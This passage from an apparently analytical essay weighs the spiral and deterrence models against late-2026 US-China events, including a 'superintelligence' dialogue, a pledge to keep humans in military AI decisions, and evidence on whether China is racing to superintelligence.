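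Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the agreement left unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

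Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The worry about misunderstanding is close to the spiral model, but Bessent also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. This goes further than Xi's understanding with President Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. Bessent added that American companies needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He saw no conflict between that competition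 and the agreement.

The Chinese account was more general. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the state news agency Xinhua reports that Xi called for closer communication about the security risks of AI and for keeping it under human control. The report mentions no agreement on military decisions, but says the two sides will draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military agreement will work.

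Aschenbrenner predicted that China would bargain once it saw that it was losing, and a supporter of the deterrence model could say that American strength brought China into talks. But Aschenbrenner expected China to accept limits on dangerous technology in return for a share of the benefits. In 2026 China did not agree to slow its AI programme, and the United States did not offer to share its own. A channel for incidents is easy to set up, and both governments would want to avoid an accidental war whichever model was right.

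The dialogue therefore fits both models, but it counts against a simple version of the spiral, in which each hostile act leads to a worse one. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules only three days before the Shenzhen meeting, yet Xi went to the airport to welcome Trump. He had not done that for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). However, a warm welcome may conceal a good deal of distrust, and China might take months to prepare a reply to the new rules.

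Xi may also have been in good humour because his position had strengthened. Analysts in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought that Trump had gained little from three summits that year while Xi's international position had improved. If Chinese leaders agree, they may think that their firmness has worked, in which case the deterrence model predicts that they will demand more.

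Some evidence should arrive soon, since Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If China responds to the November chip rules with new restrictions on rare earths and harsher language about American aims, that would support the spiral model. If it instead demands chips or a change of policy on Taiwan as a condition of continuing the dialogue, that would support the deterrence model. The incident channel offers another test, because a government that used it to admit an embarrassing failure of its own would be taking a real risk to build trust.

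### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Much of the American debate assumes that China is trying to build superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, calls this story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes him and largely agrees. Rendall and his co-authors see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they do not find China publicly talking or acting as if it meant to reach superintelligence before the United States.

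China's published plans support them. The government's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mainly about putting AI to use. It sets targets for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent of key areas of the economy by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Chinese companies also give away many of their best models, which would be strange if China were secretly seeking world domination.

The evidence for the other view comes mostly from companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's goal is artificial general intelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference that general intelligence was only a beginning and that the final goal was superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on computing and AI over three years. In October NBC News reported, in *China is starting to talk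 about AI superintelligence*, that some Americans had noticed.

That is a large sum, but Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in a single year. The comparison is not decisive, because Chinese companies cannot freely buy the best chips and might spend more if they could. Openness is also ambiguous, because a company that is behind can gain users by giving its models away and may stop once it has something worth hiding. Reports that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models would fit such a change.

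The two sides are partly talking about different things. Some Chinese companies clearly want to build superintelligence, but the public evidence suggests that the Chinese state has not made this a national priority at the expense of other uses of AI. A state programme would probably concentrate scarce chips in one or two projects instead of spreading them across the economy. It would also restrict what researchers publish and keep funding very large models that earned nothing. Chinese leaders could hide some of this, so the absence of public signs is weaker evidence about the state than about the companies.

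If China is not racing, the American lead has not yet provoked a race to superintelligence, whatever its effect on Chinese spending on chips. That weakens the strongest version of the spiral argument, but it does not show that the lead restrained anyone. A state that never meant to race looks much like one that has given up. To tell them apart, an analyst would need evidence that Chinese leaders had once planned a superintelligence programme and dropped it because the United States was too far ahead, and nobody has produced any. If China is not racing, the spiral model is mainly a warning that American talk of a race could start one, as Rendall and his co-authors fear. Chinese officials can easily find such talk, for instance in Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

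If China is racing, the American lead has failed to keep it from arming in response, although the lead might still deter an attack. It would then matter when China started. A state programme that began soon after the 2022 controls, or after a congressional commission called for an American Manhattan Project in 2024, would be good evidence for the spiral model. An earlier programme aimed at dominance would mean that the United States faces the kind of rival the deterrence model describes. Supporters of the deterrence model would still have to explain why China kept going when the United States was so far ahead in chips. They could answer that China doubts the lead will last, and has some reason to doubt it, since the gap in released models is four to nine months.
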